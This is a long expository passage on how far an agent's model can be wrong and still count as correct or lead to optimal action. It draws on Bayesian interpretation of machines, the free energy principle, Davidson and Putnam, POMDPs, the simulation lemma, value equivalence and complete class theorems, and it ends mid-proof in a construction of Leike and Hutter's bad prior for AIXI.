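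A larger set of hypotheses does not necessarily help. The two-tally machine's model allows every possible bias, including a fair coin's, so it includes the true hypothesis in the first two worlds. But it also treats the inputs as independent tosses. After 100 alternating inputs, the machine is in the state $(51, 51)$ and gives $+1$ a probability of one half, even though $+1$ is certain to come next.

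Suppose instead that an observer attributes to the counting machine a model with two hidden states, "plus next" and "minus next", that alternate. Each even count stands for certainty of "plus next", and each odd count for certainty of "minus next". From state 0, the input $+1$ moves the machine to state 1 and changes the belief to "minus next", as Bayes' rule requires. Any input out of turn is subjectively impossible, so the equation allows any belief after it. This interpretation is consistent, and all its forecasts are correct in the alternating world. The machine can therefore be right or wrong about the world only under a particular interpretation.

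### What a hidden state has to correspond to

A system can be interpreted as a valid Bayesian agent even when its model describes a world very different from its own. In one thought experiment, an agent models itself as living in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by fixed rules depending on their neighbours. It wants as many "gliders" as possible, which are small patterns of live cells that travel across the grid. But its inputs come from a light sensor in an office, and its outputs drive a motor there. Most of its predictions will be wrong, and it will probably do nothing interesting. If its model allows for sensor errors, however, no reading is impossible under the model, so the agent can keep updating its beliefs about gliders indefinitely.

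Some parts of this agent's model have a fixed connection to the office. Each light sensor reading becomes an observation in the model, and each action the agent chooses becomes a movement of the motor. The model's hidden states have no such connection. They can represent gliders even though the office contains none, because the agent's reasoning doesn't require gliders to be there.

The kind of correctness we want therefore determines what a hidden state has to correspond to. For consistency, it doesn't have to correspond to anything. For correct predictions, the hidden states only have to carry the right information about future inputs, as the bias of the imaginary coin does for the urn. To be right about interventions, the model needs hidden states that stand for things someone could change. Biologists noticed that certain species resembled each other in anatomy, physiology and behaviour,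 and inferred a common ancestor that nobody had observed. That hidden variable did correspond to something, and one can learn things about it beyond the resemblances that suggested it.

Researchers on active inference, a theory that explains perception and action as ways of reducing prediction error, disagree about how closely an agent's model must match its environment. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* cites many works according to which the model must reproduce the structure of the environment or synchronise with it. It also quotes a standard treatment in which agents represent hidden states that "may or may not exist in the external world". The paper adds the practical criterion that a model is close enough if it captures what affects the agent's ability to get what it prefers. Such a model may be false in many ways and still lead to the right actions.

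### The free energy principle's derived model

In its original form, the free energy principle was one of the theories that tie the model most closely to the world. It applies to a physical system that can be divided into internal states, external states and a boundary between them, called a Markov blanket. Given the state of the blanket, the internal and external states are statistically independent. Free energy is an upper limit on how improbable the system's sensory states are, and the principle describes a system that persists as one that keeps free energy low. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) make the strong claim that things that exist for some time acquire the statistics of their environment, and so seem to represent it.

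In their appendix, Virgo and colleagues tried to find the parts of a reasoner in this theory. They call the results preliminary. Leaving out actions, and writing $x$ for an external state, $s$ for a sensory state and $m$ for an internal state, the construction runs as follows:

1. Assume that the whole system is stationary, which means that the joint probability $p(x, s, m)$ of its states does not change over time.
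2. Take the model from this distribution. The probability of a sensory state given an external state is $\phi(s \mid x) = p(s \mid x)$.
3. For each sensory state, find the average internal state and the average external state that go with it. Matching these averages gives a "synchronisation map" $\sigma$ from internal to external states.
4. Interpret each internal state $m$ as a bell-shaped belief centred on $\sigma(m)$.

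Suppose that when a sensor reads 5, the internal state averages 2 and the temperature outside averages 17 degrees. Internal state 2 then stands for a belief centred on 17 degrees. This belief can be inaccurate, since the temperature may be 19 degrees on a particular day when the sensor reads 5. But the model cannot be misspecified, because its probabilities are those of the environment.

We take the model from a fixed distribution, so we have to assume the environment is stationary. This assumption excludes many cases in which we would want to call an agent wrong. In Edinburgh, for example, the probability of getting a van through Greenside Lane changed when the steps were built. A single distribution for the years before and after would not describe either period or the map in the satnav.

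That is why Biehl and Virgo keep the agent's model separate from its true environment, which makes the stationarity assumption unnecessary. The best interpretation could still be the one whose model most resembles the environment, and Virgo and colleagues suggest that this may be an important idea behind the free energy principle. In their framework, it would be a way to choose among interpretations that have already been shown to be consistent.

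Work closer to the original theory soon made the same separation. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) examined the principle's assumptions in simple linear systems, because hardly anyone had tested it in concrete cases. According to Biehl and Virgo, Thomas Parr, who works on the principle, also allowed a model chosen independently of the actual environment in his comment on the paper that year. In *Message Passing and Metabolism* (2021), Parr had still started from a system's steady state and interpreted it as measuring the evidence for a model.

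Later statements of the principle do not all take the same side:

- Karl Friston and his co-authors, in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), write that to simulate a system one must specify a model that suits its behaviour, and that this commits one to a falsifiable theory. A model chosen in this way has to fit what the system does, which leaves room for it to differ from the environment.
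- *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics* (2023), the reply by Aguilera's group to comments on their article, describes several technical theories under the principle's name. Their criticism had concerned only one of them.
- *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a review, still derives the central result for a system in a steady state, where overall probabilities stay constant.
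- *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) presents the dynamics as the core mathematical result and the attribution of beliefs as an additional interpretation of them.

The derivation from a steady state therefore rules out false models, but the free energy principle as a whole does not, because researchers who specify a model to simulate an agent can choose a false one. Ramstead and colleagues also warn that by "belief" they mean only a probability distribution, not an everyday belief whose content could be true or false.

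### Davidson on massive error

A much older argument about everyday beliefs holds that an agent cannot be wrong about nearly everything. The philosopher Donald Davidson claimed in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983) that most of the beliefs in a coherent set must be true. He argued this from what it takes to interpret somebody.

An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language doesn't know what his sentences mean or what he believes, and she can't work out one without the other. If he utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, it may mean that it is raining or, if he is always wrong about the weather, that the sun is shining. She can make progress only by assuming that he is mostly right about plain matters like the weather. Davidson called this the principle of charity, and he thought interpretation was impossible without it. If we couldn't interpret someone as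 mostly right, we would have no reason to attribute beliefs to him at all.

So far the argument shows only that the speaker must mostly agree with his interpreter, and they could both be wrong. Davidson therefore imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world. She would have to use the same method, so she would also find that the speaker mostly agrees with her. Since her beliefs are true, most of his must be too. Davidson also argued more directly that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. If rain regularly causes a man's belief, then the belief is about rain, and he can't be wrong about rain most of the time.

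Davidson's conclusion allows any particular belief to be false. The driver in Greenside Lane is not a counterexample, because he was right about streets, vans, steps and Edinburgh.

Philosophers have challenged the step from interpretation to truth in several ways. One objection is that charity is an assumption an interpreter has to make in order to begin, and an unavoidable assumption can still be false. In *Davidson's Theism?* (1985), Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected to the appeal to an interpreter who knows everything. They argued that even if such an interpreter would find our beliefs mostly true, nothing follows about our actual beliefs unless the interpreter exists or our situation would be the same if it did.

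Richard Grandy had already proposed a different rule for interpreters in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Suppose a guest at a party says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man he can see is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only real martini is in the garden, out of the guest's sight, and a philosopher is drinking it. An interpreter who maximises true beliefs would take the remark to be about the man in the garden. Grandy thought it more sensible to attribute an understandable mistake to the guest. Under his "principle of humanity", an interpreter attributes the beliefs that a person in the speaker's position could be expected to have. If that position is misleading enough, these could include many false beliefs.

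Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs, so he would not have applied his argument to a counting machine. But suppose we used charity to choose among the machine's interpretations. In the world with the 0.75 coin, a charitable observer could keep the two-coin model. With a fair coin, she would choose the version in which both coins have a chance of 0.5, and in the alternating world she would choose "plus next" and "minus next". The machine would then have a correct model in all three worlds. But if we moved it from one world to another, the meaning of its beliefs would change at that moment, though nothing inside it had changed. Virgo and his co-authors want to be able to describe such a move as making a reasoner wrong, so they cannot let the environment alone determine the interpretation.

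### Putnam's brains in vats

Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion from a theory of reference in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined a universe in which all sentient creatures have always been brains in a vat, connected to a computer that gives them the experience of an ordinary world. Nearly all their beliefs would seem to be false. Putnam asked whether they could even think that they were brains in a vat.

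Putnam's answer depends on the claim that a word or an image refers to something only if it has a suitable connection to it. If an ant happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand, it has not drawn Churchill, because it has no connection to him. The brains have never had contact with real vats in the way that we have, so their word "vat" refers at most to the vats in the simulation, or to the parts of the program that produce them. Their sentence "we are brains in a vat" therefore means that they are brains in a simulated vat, which is false. If we are not brains in a vat, the sentence is also false when we use it, so Putnam concluded that it is false whoever thinks it.

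Putnam's argument works only if the brain has always been in the vat. If someone had moved your brain into a vat last night, your word "vat" would still refer to real vats, and your belief that you are in bed would be false. Anthony Brueckner, in *Brains in a Vat* (1986), found a gap in the argument even for a brain that has always been in a vat. Putnam's reasoning shows that the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false in whatever language you speak. To conclude that you are not a brain in a vat, you have to know that your words have their ordinary meaning, which seems to require already knowing that you are not in a vat. Thomas Nagel replied to Putnam in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that if the brains cannot express what is wrong with their situation, they are worse off than the sceptic claimed.

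David Chalmers accepts more of Putnam's conclusion in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003). He argues that lifelong inhabitants of a simulation would have mostly true beliefs about tables and trees, because in their world tables and trees are made of computation. They might be wrong about the underlying nature of these things, but they could still be right about where a table is, just as someone who knows nothing about atoms can be.

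These theories would change how we describe the agent that models itself in the Game of Life. If moving shadows in the office regularly caused its "glider" beliefs, then under Putnam's approach those beliefs would seem to be about shadows, and some of them might be true. In the formal theory, "glider" and "coin A" are labels for elements of a mathematical set. The consistency equation does not specify how these labels connect to the world, so it cannot determine whether the agent has a false belief about a coin or a true belief about something else.

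An agent's forecasts of its own inputs don't depend on any theory of reference in this way. In the alternating world, the two-coin model gives probability 0.625 to a $+1$ that never comes, whatever "coin A" refers to. An observer can avoid that error by choosing another model, but in some worlds every model makes some wrong forecasts. For example, if the counting machine's inputs repeat the pattern $+1, +1, -1$, the machine is in state 1 after both the first and third inputs. The next two inputs are $+1$ and $-1$ after the first, but $+1$ and $+1$ after the third. Each state stands for a single belief, so the forecast must be the same both times, and no interpretation can make it right in both cases.

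## Optimal by the agent's own model

A wrong forecast does no harm until an agent acts on it, and the counting machine only receives alternating inputs. To see how much harm its errors could do, we need to give it outputs and a goal. An action then has model-relative optimality if it is the best one according to the agent's model, though it may not be the best one in the true environment.

### Choosing an action for a belief

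Biehl and Virgo define the optimal policy with the Bellman equation, a standard tool for planning over time. Let $\hat V(b)$ be the highest expected total reward that the agent can get from belief $b$ onwards. The hat means that we calculate it with the agent's own model. The equation is

$$\hat V(b) = \max_{a}\left[\sum_h b(h)\,r(h,a) \;+\; \gamma\sum_s \Pr(s\mid b,a)\,\hat V(b_{a,s})\right].$$

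- The first sum is the immediate reward that the agent expects from action $a$, averaged over the hidden states according to its belief.
- $\Pr(s \mid b,a)$ is the forecast probability of observation $s$ after that action.
- $b_{a,s}$ is the belief that Bayes' rule requires after action $a$ and observation $s$, so $\hat V(b_{a,s})$ is the best expected total from that point on, which the discount factor $\gamma$ then reduces.
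- The maximum picks the action for which the immediate and later rewards add up to the most. This is the optimal policy's action, $\hat\pi(b)$.

The function $\hat V$ appears on both sides because the value of a belief depends on the values of the beliefs that may follow it. Solving the equation means finding a function that satisfies it for every belief.

Suppose that, compared with going round, taking the lane saves the driver 10 minutes if it is open and loses her 15 if it is closed. Before she sees any sign, her probability that it is open is 0.9, so taking it saves her an expected $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 15 = 7.5$ minutes. After the first roadworks sign, the probability is 0.53. Taking the lane would now lose her an expected 1.8 minutes or so, so going round is better.

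But suppose she could also make a one-minute phone call to find out whether the lane is open. She would then take the lane if it is open and go round if it is closed, saving about 4.3 minutes in expectation after subtracting the minute spent on the call. The call's immediate reward is negative, and it is the best action only because of the second sum, since the call leads to a more useful belief.

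### When a machine solves a POMDP

Biehl and Virgo give two conditions under which a machine with outputs has a consistent interpretation as a solution to a POMDP, with its inputs as the observations and its outputs as the actions.

1. The interpretation map and the POMDP's transition rule satisfy the consistency equation, with the machine's output in each state as the action.
2. In every state $m$, the output $\omega(m)$ is the optimal action for the belief that goes with that state: $\omega(m) = \hat\pi(\psi(m))$.

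The two conditions depend on each other. When the Bellman equation assigns a value to an action, it assumes that the agent will update its beliefs correctly afterwards. If the machine's next state stood for some other belief, the calculation would not apply to the machine. Biehl and Virgo's Proposition 1 rules this out. It states that if the machine is in state $m$ and receives an input $i$ that has a positive probability under the interpretation, then every state $m'$ to which it can move satisfies

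$$\psi(\cdot \mid m') = b_{a,i}, \qquad \text{where } b = \psi(\cdot \mid m) \text{ and } a = \hat\pi(b).$$

The machine's next belief is the one used in the Bellman equation, so $\hat V(\psi(m))$ is the optimal value for the machine in state $m$. The proposition doesn't cover subjectively impossible inputs, but even after one of these, the machine's output must be optimal for its new belief.

A machine can therefore solve its POMDP perfectly and still achieve nothing in the world. The rewards are used only to calculate $\hat\pi$, and the machine never observes them, so only its ordinary inputs could show that its actions are turning out badly.

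To show that such machines exist, Biehl and Virgo built one from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes Over the Infinite Horizon* (1978). The problem has two hidden states, two actions and two observations. The machine's state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the hidden state is 1. The machine outputs action 1 when $m$ is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

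We can check one of its moves. At $m = 0$, the belief is certain of hidden state 2, and the machine outputs action 1. According to the model, the hidden state then becomes 1 or 2 with equal probability. Input 1 has probability 0.2 if the new hidden state is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2. After input 1, Bayes' rule therefore gives hidden state 1 a probability of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.25.$$

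The machine's own formula for this move is $15/(6m+20) - 1/2$, which also equals 0.25 at $m=0$. The new state is above the threshold, so the machine outputs action 2 next.

This machine applies a fixed formula to its state and compares the result with a fixed number, without planning. Sondik did the planning when he proved that the threshold policy is optimal, and Biehl and Virgo rely on his proof. A machine can therefore count as solving a POMDP without working out the solution itself, as long as it behaves as the solution requires.

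### Letting the counting machine bet

The counting machine becomes an agent of this kind if it can bet on its inputs. In each round it can bet 1 on the next input or abstain at no cost. If it bets, it wins 1 if it is right, loses 1 if it is wrong, and pays a fee of 0.2 either way.

We keep the model with two coins, A and B, that give $+1$ with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. A bet on $+1$ is worth $0.75 - 0.25 - 0.2 = 0.30$ on average if the coin is A, and $-0.70$ if it is B. A bet on $-1$ is worth $-0.70$ if the coin is A and $0.30$ if it is B. These averages are the rewards $r(h,a)$ of the POMDP.

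The bet doesn't affect the coin, and the machine receives the next input whether or not it bets. The second sum in the Bellman equation is therefore the same for all actions, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. In state 1, the belief in coin A is 0.75, so a bet on $+1$ has an expected reward of $0.75 \times 0.30 - 0.25 \times 0.70 = 0.05$.

| State $k$ | Forecast probability of $+1$ | Expected gain from betting on $+1$ | Best action by the model |
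|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.20 | Abstain |
| 1 | 0.625 | +0.05 | Bet on $+1$ |
| 2 | 0.70 | +0.20 | Bet on $+1$ |
| 3 | 0.73 | +0.26 | Bet on $+1$ |

As $k$ grows, the expected gain approaches 0.30. The negative states mirror the positive ones, so the optimal policy is to bet on the sign of $k$ and abstain at 0. The machine solves the POMDP if its outputs follow this policy.

An agent's outputs narrow down the possible interpretations of it. Considered only as a reasoner, the counting machine had a consistent interpretation for every pair of coins with chances $p$ and $1-p$. In state 1, a bet on $+1$ has an expected gain of $(2p-1)^2 - 0.2$, which is positive only if $p$ is above about 0.72 (or below 0.28, which swaps the two coins). So a machine that bets in state 1 can't be optimal under an interpretation with coins of 0.6 and 0.4, even though its belief updates are consistent with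 them. This conclusion depends on the payoffs, and an observer who can choose the rewards and the prior freely can make a policy optimal in many more ways.

### Expected, actual and best value

We can let the machine bet in three worlds that its model doesn't describe. With a fair coin, each bet loses the 0.20 fee on average. Under strict alternation starting with $+1$, the machine abstains in state 0, moves to state 1 and bets on another $+1$. The next input is always $-1$, so every bet loses 1.20. With a coin that gives $+1$ with probability 0.7, each bet on $+1$ gains 0.20 on average. The model is still wrong, because neither of its coins has that probability, but betting on $+1$ is the right action.

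To compare these results, we have to distinguish three quantities. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that is optimal according to the agent's model, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy that someone who knew the true environment would choose, given the same actions and observations.

- The expected value, $\hat V^{\hat\pi}$, is what the agent's policy is worth according to its own model.
- The actual value, $V^{\hat\pi}$, is what the same policy is worth in the true environment.
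- The best value, $V^{\pi^*}$, is what the truly best policy is worth in the true environment.

Over 100 rounds, counting all rounds equally, the averages are:

| Source of inputs | Expected value | Actual value | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | +28.4 | −18.4 | 0 |
| Strict alternation | +28.4 | −60 | +80 |
| Coin with chance 0.7 | +28.4 | +18.0 | +20 |

The expected value is the same in every row because it depends only on the model and the initial belief. The gap between expected and actual value measures how disappointed the agent would be if it knew its winnings. The agent's loss, or regret, is the gap between the best possible value and the actual value. The two gaps can be very different. With the 0.7 coin, the machine falls 10.4 short of its expectation but only 2 short of the best possible result.

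An agent can even get exactly what it expects and still do badly. Suppose a machine always abstains, and its model treats every input as a fair coin toss. Abstaining is optimal by that model, and the machine expects 0. In the alternating world it does get 0, but it would get about 80 by always betting on the opposite of the last input.

Part of the loss may also come from a lack of evidence rather than a wrong model. Suppose we replace the chances of 0.75 and 0.25 with 0.7 and 0.3, so that the model contains the truth in the 0.7 world. The agent still has to find out which coin it faces. Its optimal policy now also abstains in states 1 and −1, and it earns about 18.1 over 100 rounds. The wrong chances therefore account for only about 0.1 of the original machine's loss of 2. Nearly all of the rest comes from not knowing the coin at the start.

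The comparison works because the next input settles each bet in both the model and the true environment. But in general, a POMDP's reward depends on hidden states, which may not exist in the true environment. For example, if an agent in an office wants as many gliders as possible, it has an expected value under its model, but its actual value is undefined until we decide what in the office would count as a glider.

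### How much a wrong model can cost

The simulation lemma bounds the loss that a small error in the model can cause. It is a basic theorem of reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn to act from experience. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, who published it in 2002.

The lemma compares the values of the same policy in the model and in the true environment. It assumes that the two have the same states and actions, that the agent observes the current state, and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the modelled reward, and $\delta$ the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. In this notation, the original lemma states that for every policy $\pi$,

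$$\left|V^{\pi} - \hat V^{\pi}\right| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, or roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. It is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. It is also the highest possible total reward. Errors about rewards grow in proportion to the horizon, but errors about transitions grow with its square, because an agent that is wrong about its next state is also wrong about everything that follows from it.

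The original bound is often too pessimistic, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out. Its proof in effect lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the probability on which the model and the environment still agree. After $t$ steps this is at least $(1-\delta)^t$, which leads to the bound

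$$\left|V^{\pi} - \hat V^{\pi}\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

Suppose the rewards are right and the model misplaces 1% of the probability. With an effective horizon of 10, the old bound is 0.90 and the new one is 0.83, out of a possible 10. With a horizon of 100, the old bound is 99 and the new one is about 50, out of a possible 100. If the model misplaces 10% at this longer horizon, the old bound is 990, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum of 100, and the new one is about 91.

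Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches this bound, so no better bound is possible in general. To illustrate the case, suppose a woman has a secure job that pays 1 a month, but she wrongly believes that each month she has a 1% chance of losing it for good. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the job is worth 100, but her error of one percentage point a month leads her to value it at about 50.

### From a wrong value to a wrong choice

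The lemma covers a single policy, whereas a loss comes from choosing the wrong one. Lobel and Parr connect the two by splitting the loss into three differences:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = \left(V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}\right) + \left(\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}\right) + \left(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\right).$$

The first bracket is the model's error in valuing the truly best policy, and the last is its error in valuing the chosen policy, $\hat\pi$. The simulation lemma bounds both. The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy according to the model. The loss is therefore at most twice the largest error in value.

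Suppose the woman can move to another job, which pays 0.6 a month and which she correctly regards as secure. That job is worth 60, and her model values her first job at 50, so the move is optimal by her model, but it costs her 40. Her error is about 50 for the first job and 0 for the second, so the loss stays within the bound.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same three brackets for policies optimised in an imperfect simulator. It also divides the error in value into two parts. The simulator can be wrong about how a state responds to an action, and about how often each state will occur. The woman's model has only the second kind of error, because she knows exactly what she earns while she has the job.

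Whether an error causes a loss depends on how far apart the options are in value. According to *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), if the agent's estimate for every option is within $e$ of the truth, and the best option is better than the next by more than $2e$, the agent is certain to choose it. In the world with the 0.7 coin, betting on $+1$ is really worth 0.20 more than abstaining. From state 2 upwards, the machine's errors are always below 0.10, so its choice must be right. In state 1, the error is 0.15, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The machine still chooses correctly there, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

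These results assume that the agent observes the state. They can also cover an agent that doesn't if we treat its whole history of observations and actions as the state, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *Dual-Frontier*. The model error is then the error in the agent's forecasts of what it will observe next. For the two-coin model in the alternating world, that error is so large that the bound allows almost any loss.

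### Agents that do not optimise

The three-bracket argument depends on the agent choosing the policy that is best according to its own model. Without this assumption, the middle bracket can be positive, and a small model error no longer guarantees a small loss.

Zhu and colleagues, in a preprint still under review, prove this with an agent that has three actions. The first two are worth 0 and the third is worth 1. The agent's model is right about everything except the first action, to which it assigns a small positive value such as 0.001. The agent takes the second action if the model gives the first a positive value, and the third otherwise. It would get 1 with a correct model but gets 0 with this one, and the loss stays at 1 however small the error is.

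If we reverse the rule, the same tiny error makes the agent take the third action instead of the second, and the agent gains 1 as a result. So for an arbitrary decision rule, the size of the model error does not limit how much the error helps or hurts.

People do follow rules with sharp triggers, although this one looks contrived. Someone who cancels a picnic whenever the forecast chance of rain is above zero will stay at home if an error raises the forecast from zero to 0.1%. The picnic may still be the better choice by her own beliefs and preferences.

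Zhu and colleagues recover a bound for agents that come close to optimising. The loss is at most the sum of the largest error in any policy's value, the error in the chosen policy's value, and the amount by which the chosen policy falls short of the best one according to the model. In the three-action example this shortfall is 1, so the bound correctly allows a loss of 1. Biehl and Virgo's agents have no shortfall because, by definition, they take the optimal action in every state.

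A tiny error in its model can change even a perfect optimiser's choice, but only between options that are nearly equal. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with slightly less, but the model rates the second slightly higher. If the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.49, and the model assigns 0.51 to the second, the agent picks the wrong action. With a prize of 100, this lowers its expected winnings by 1.

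Zhu and colleagues conclude that an agent should compare its model's possible error with the advantage at stake in each decision. They tested a rule that departs from a reference action only if the predicted gain exceeds a bound on the model's error. In simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, accepting every change that looked beneficial caused harm in 5.10% of 11,520 cases, and their rule reduced this to 0.30%. An agent that follows such a rule passes up some actions that are optimal by its model because the model may be wrong.

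### Models that only get the values right

The simulation lemma starts from errors in a model's probabilities, but even very large errors of this kind can leave the agent's choices unchanged. Zhu and colleagues describe a world in which each outcome has two features, only one of which affects the reward. The model gives the right probabilities for that feature and is always wrong about the other, so it never predicts the complete outcome correctly but still assigns the correct value to every policy.

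This suggests judging a model by the values it gives, as Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed. Let $v$ be a function that assigns a value to each state. For a policy $\pi$, the Bellman operator of a model calculates the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average of $v$ over the next states:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,a) + \gamma\, v(x')\,\right].$$

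Here $x$ is the current state, $a$ the action that $\pi$ chooses and $x'$ the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans using only these policies and functions will make the same plans with either model.

For example, suppose a delivery van that takes the motorway arrives early or late, with probability 1/2 each. Arriving early is worth 10, on time 5 and late 0. A model in which the van is always on time is wrong about every trip. It still gives the motorway the correct average value of 5, so a driver who only wants to compare routes by average value loses nothing by using it.

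The model fails when the driver uses it for something else. If a new customer pays 1 for arriving exactly on time and nothing otherwise, the model gives the motorway a value of 1 when the true value is 0. In this example, only the true probabilities give correct results for both measures. Grimm and colleagues proved that, in general, adding policies and functions can shrink the set of models that are value equivalent to the true environment but never enlarge it. If we require equivalence for all policies and all functions, only a perfectly accurate model is left.

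The most accurate model available is not always the most useful. Models are commonly fitted by maximum likelihood, which selects the model that makes the observed data most probable. Suppose the driver can choose only between the "always on time" model and one in which the van is early with probability 0.6 and late with probability 0.4. Maximum likelihood selects the second, because the first makes every observed trip impossible. But the second gives the motorway a value of 6, while the first gives the correct value of 5. Grimm and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood can miss an available value-equivalent model in this way.

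Grimm and colleagues also compared the two methods experimentally. They collected data by acting at random, fitted a limited model by each method, found the best policy for that model and then ran the policy in the real task. The tasks included moving through a grid of four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. Models fitted for value generally led to better results, especially when the model's capacity was most restricted. Grimm and colleagues suggest that this principle helps to explain the success of MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, notes that standard methods may model parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

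Value equivalence is thus a further standard of correctness, and a weaker one than correct prediction if the agent has only a few purposes.

However, the definition assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. An agent with hidden states also uses its model to interpret what it observes, and a value-equivalent model can fail at this. A driver who believed that the van is always on time would give both early and late arrivals probability zero. The model would give the motorway the right value before the first trip, but once the van arrived early or late, Bayes' rule would no longer determine what the driver should believe.

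## Whether any behaviour can be called optimal

The van in Greenside Lane followed the best route on an outdated map. An observer could also claim that the driver had an accurate map and wanted to reach a flight of steps, and the turn would be optimal under that interpretation too. If observers may adjust both the map and the destination to fit what a driver did, it is hard to see what would count as a mistake.

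This objection to the idea of model-relative optimality has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An action is optimal only relative to a model and a goal.
2. The interpreter may choose both.
3. For every behaviour, some choice of model and goal makes it optimal.
4. Therefore, calling a behaviour optimal says nothing about it.

The first premise follows from the definition. Biehl and Virgo's framework allows the second, since neither the hidden states nor the rewards have to exist. The third is a mathematical claim whose truth depends on how much the interpreter may choose.

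### Choosing only the prior

Suppose the interpreter has to accept the agent's goal and its assumptions about how evidence arises, and can choose only the agent's prior. Statisticians have studied this case since the 1940s. A decision rule assigns an action to each possible observation, and its risk in a state of the world is its expected loss there. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, and Bayes if it minimises the average risk under some prior.

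Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved under weak conditions that a statistician can consider only a certain class of decision rules, because for every rule outside the class, some rule inside it has risk that is no higher in any state. Statisticians call such results complete class theorems. McGregor and colleagues summarise their general form as the claim that any rule not dominated by another is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

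For example, suppose a guesser sees one toss of a coin and has to say whether it is coin A or coin B. The chances are 0.75 and 0.25, as before, and she loses 1 if she is wrong.

| Rule | Risk if the coin is A | Risk if it is B | Prior probability of A for which the rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say A | 0 | 1 | 0.75 or more |
| Always say B | 1 | 0 | 0.25 or less |
| Say A after $+1$, B after $-1$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
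| Say B after $+1$, A after $-1$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | None |

A guesser who ignores the toss and always says A is optimal if she was at least 75% sure of A beforehand. But no prior makes the last rule optimal, because the third rule dominates it. To call the last rule optimal, the interpreter has to change something other than the prior, for example by swapping the two coins' chances in the guesser's model or by claiming that she wants to be wrong. Being free to choose the prior is therefore not enough to establish the third premise.

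The theorem also has limits. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, explain that every admissible rule is Bayes if there are finitely many states and all losses are finite, but not in general. In a standard exception, someone estimates a temperature from one reading with bell-shaped errors, wants to minimise the squared error, and reports the reading itself. No other rule dominates this one, but any genuine prior would make the estimate differ from the reading in some cases. The rule is optimal only under a "flat prior" spread evenly over an infinite line, which is not a probability distribution.

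Duanmu and Roy restored the connection by using priors that may contain infinitely small probabilities. They proved that a rule is infinitely close to optimal under some such prior exactly when no other rule beats it by a fixed margin in every state. They also showed that ordinary priors are enough if the set of states is compact (for numbers, closed and bounded) and the risks vary continuously.

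### A prior that punishes every departure

An interpreter has much more freedom if the prior covers whole environments, which can differ in how they respond to the agent's actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a suitable prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. AIXI is a theoretical agent that treats every computable environment as possible and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

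Let $\pi$ be the policy that we want to make optimal, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary mixture of all computable environments. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we scale values to the same range. The construction adds an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. For a small number $\varepsilon$, the new mixture is

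$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The two weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. The proof then has four steps:

1. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions. No observation favours either, so $\nu$ keeps a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the total weight and $\xi$ keeps $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.
2. Following $\pi$ is worth the same in both, namely its value under $\xi$.
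3. Departing from $\pi$ is worth 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ overall.
4. As long as the value of $\pi$ is above $\varepsilon$, following it is therefore the only optimal choice.

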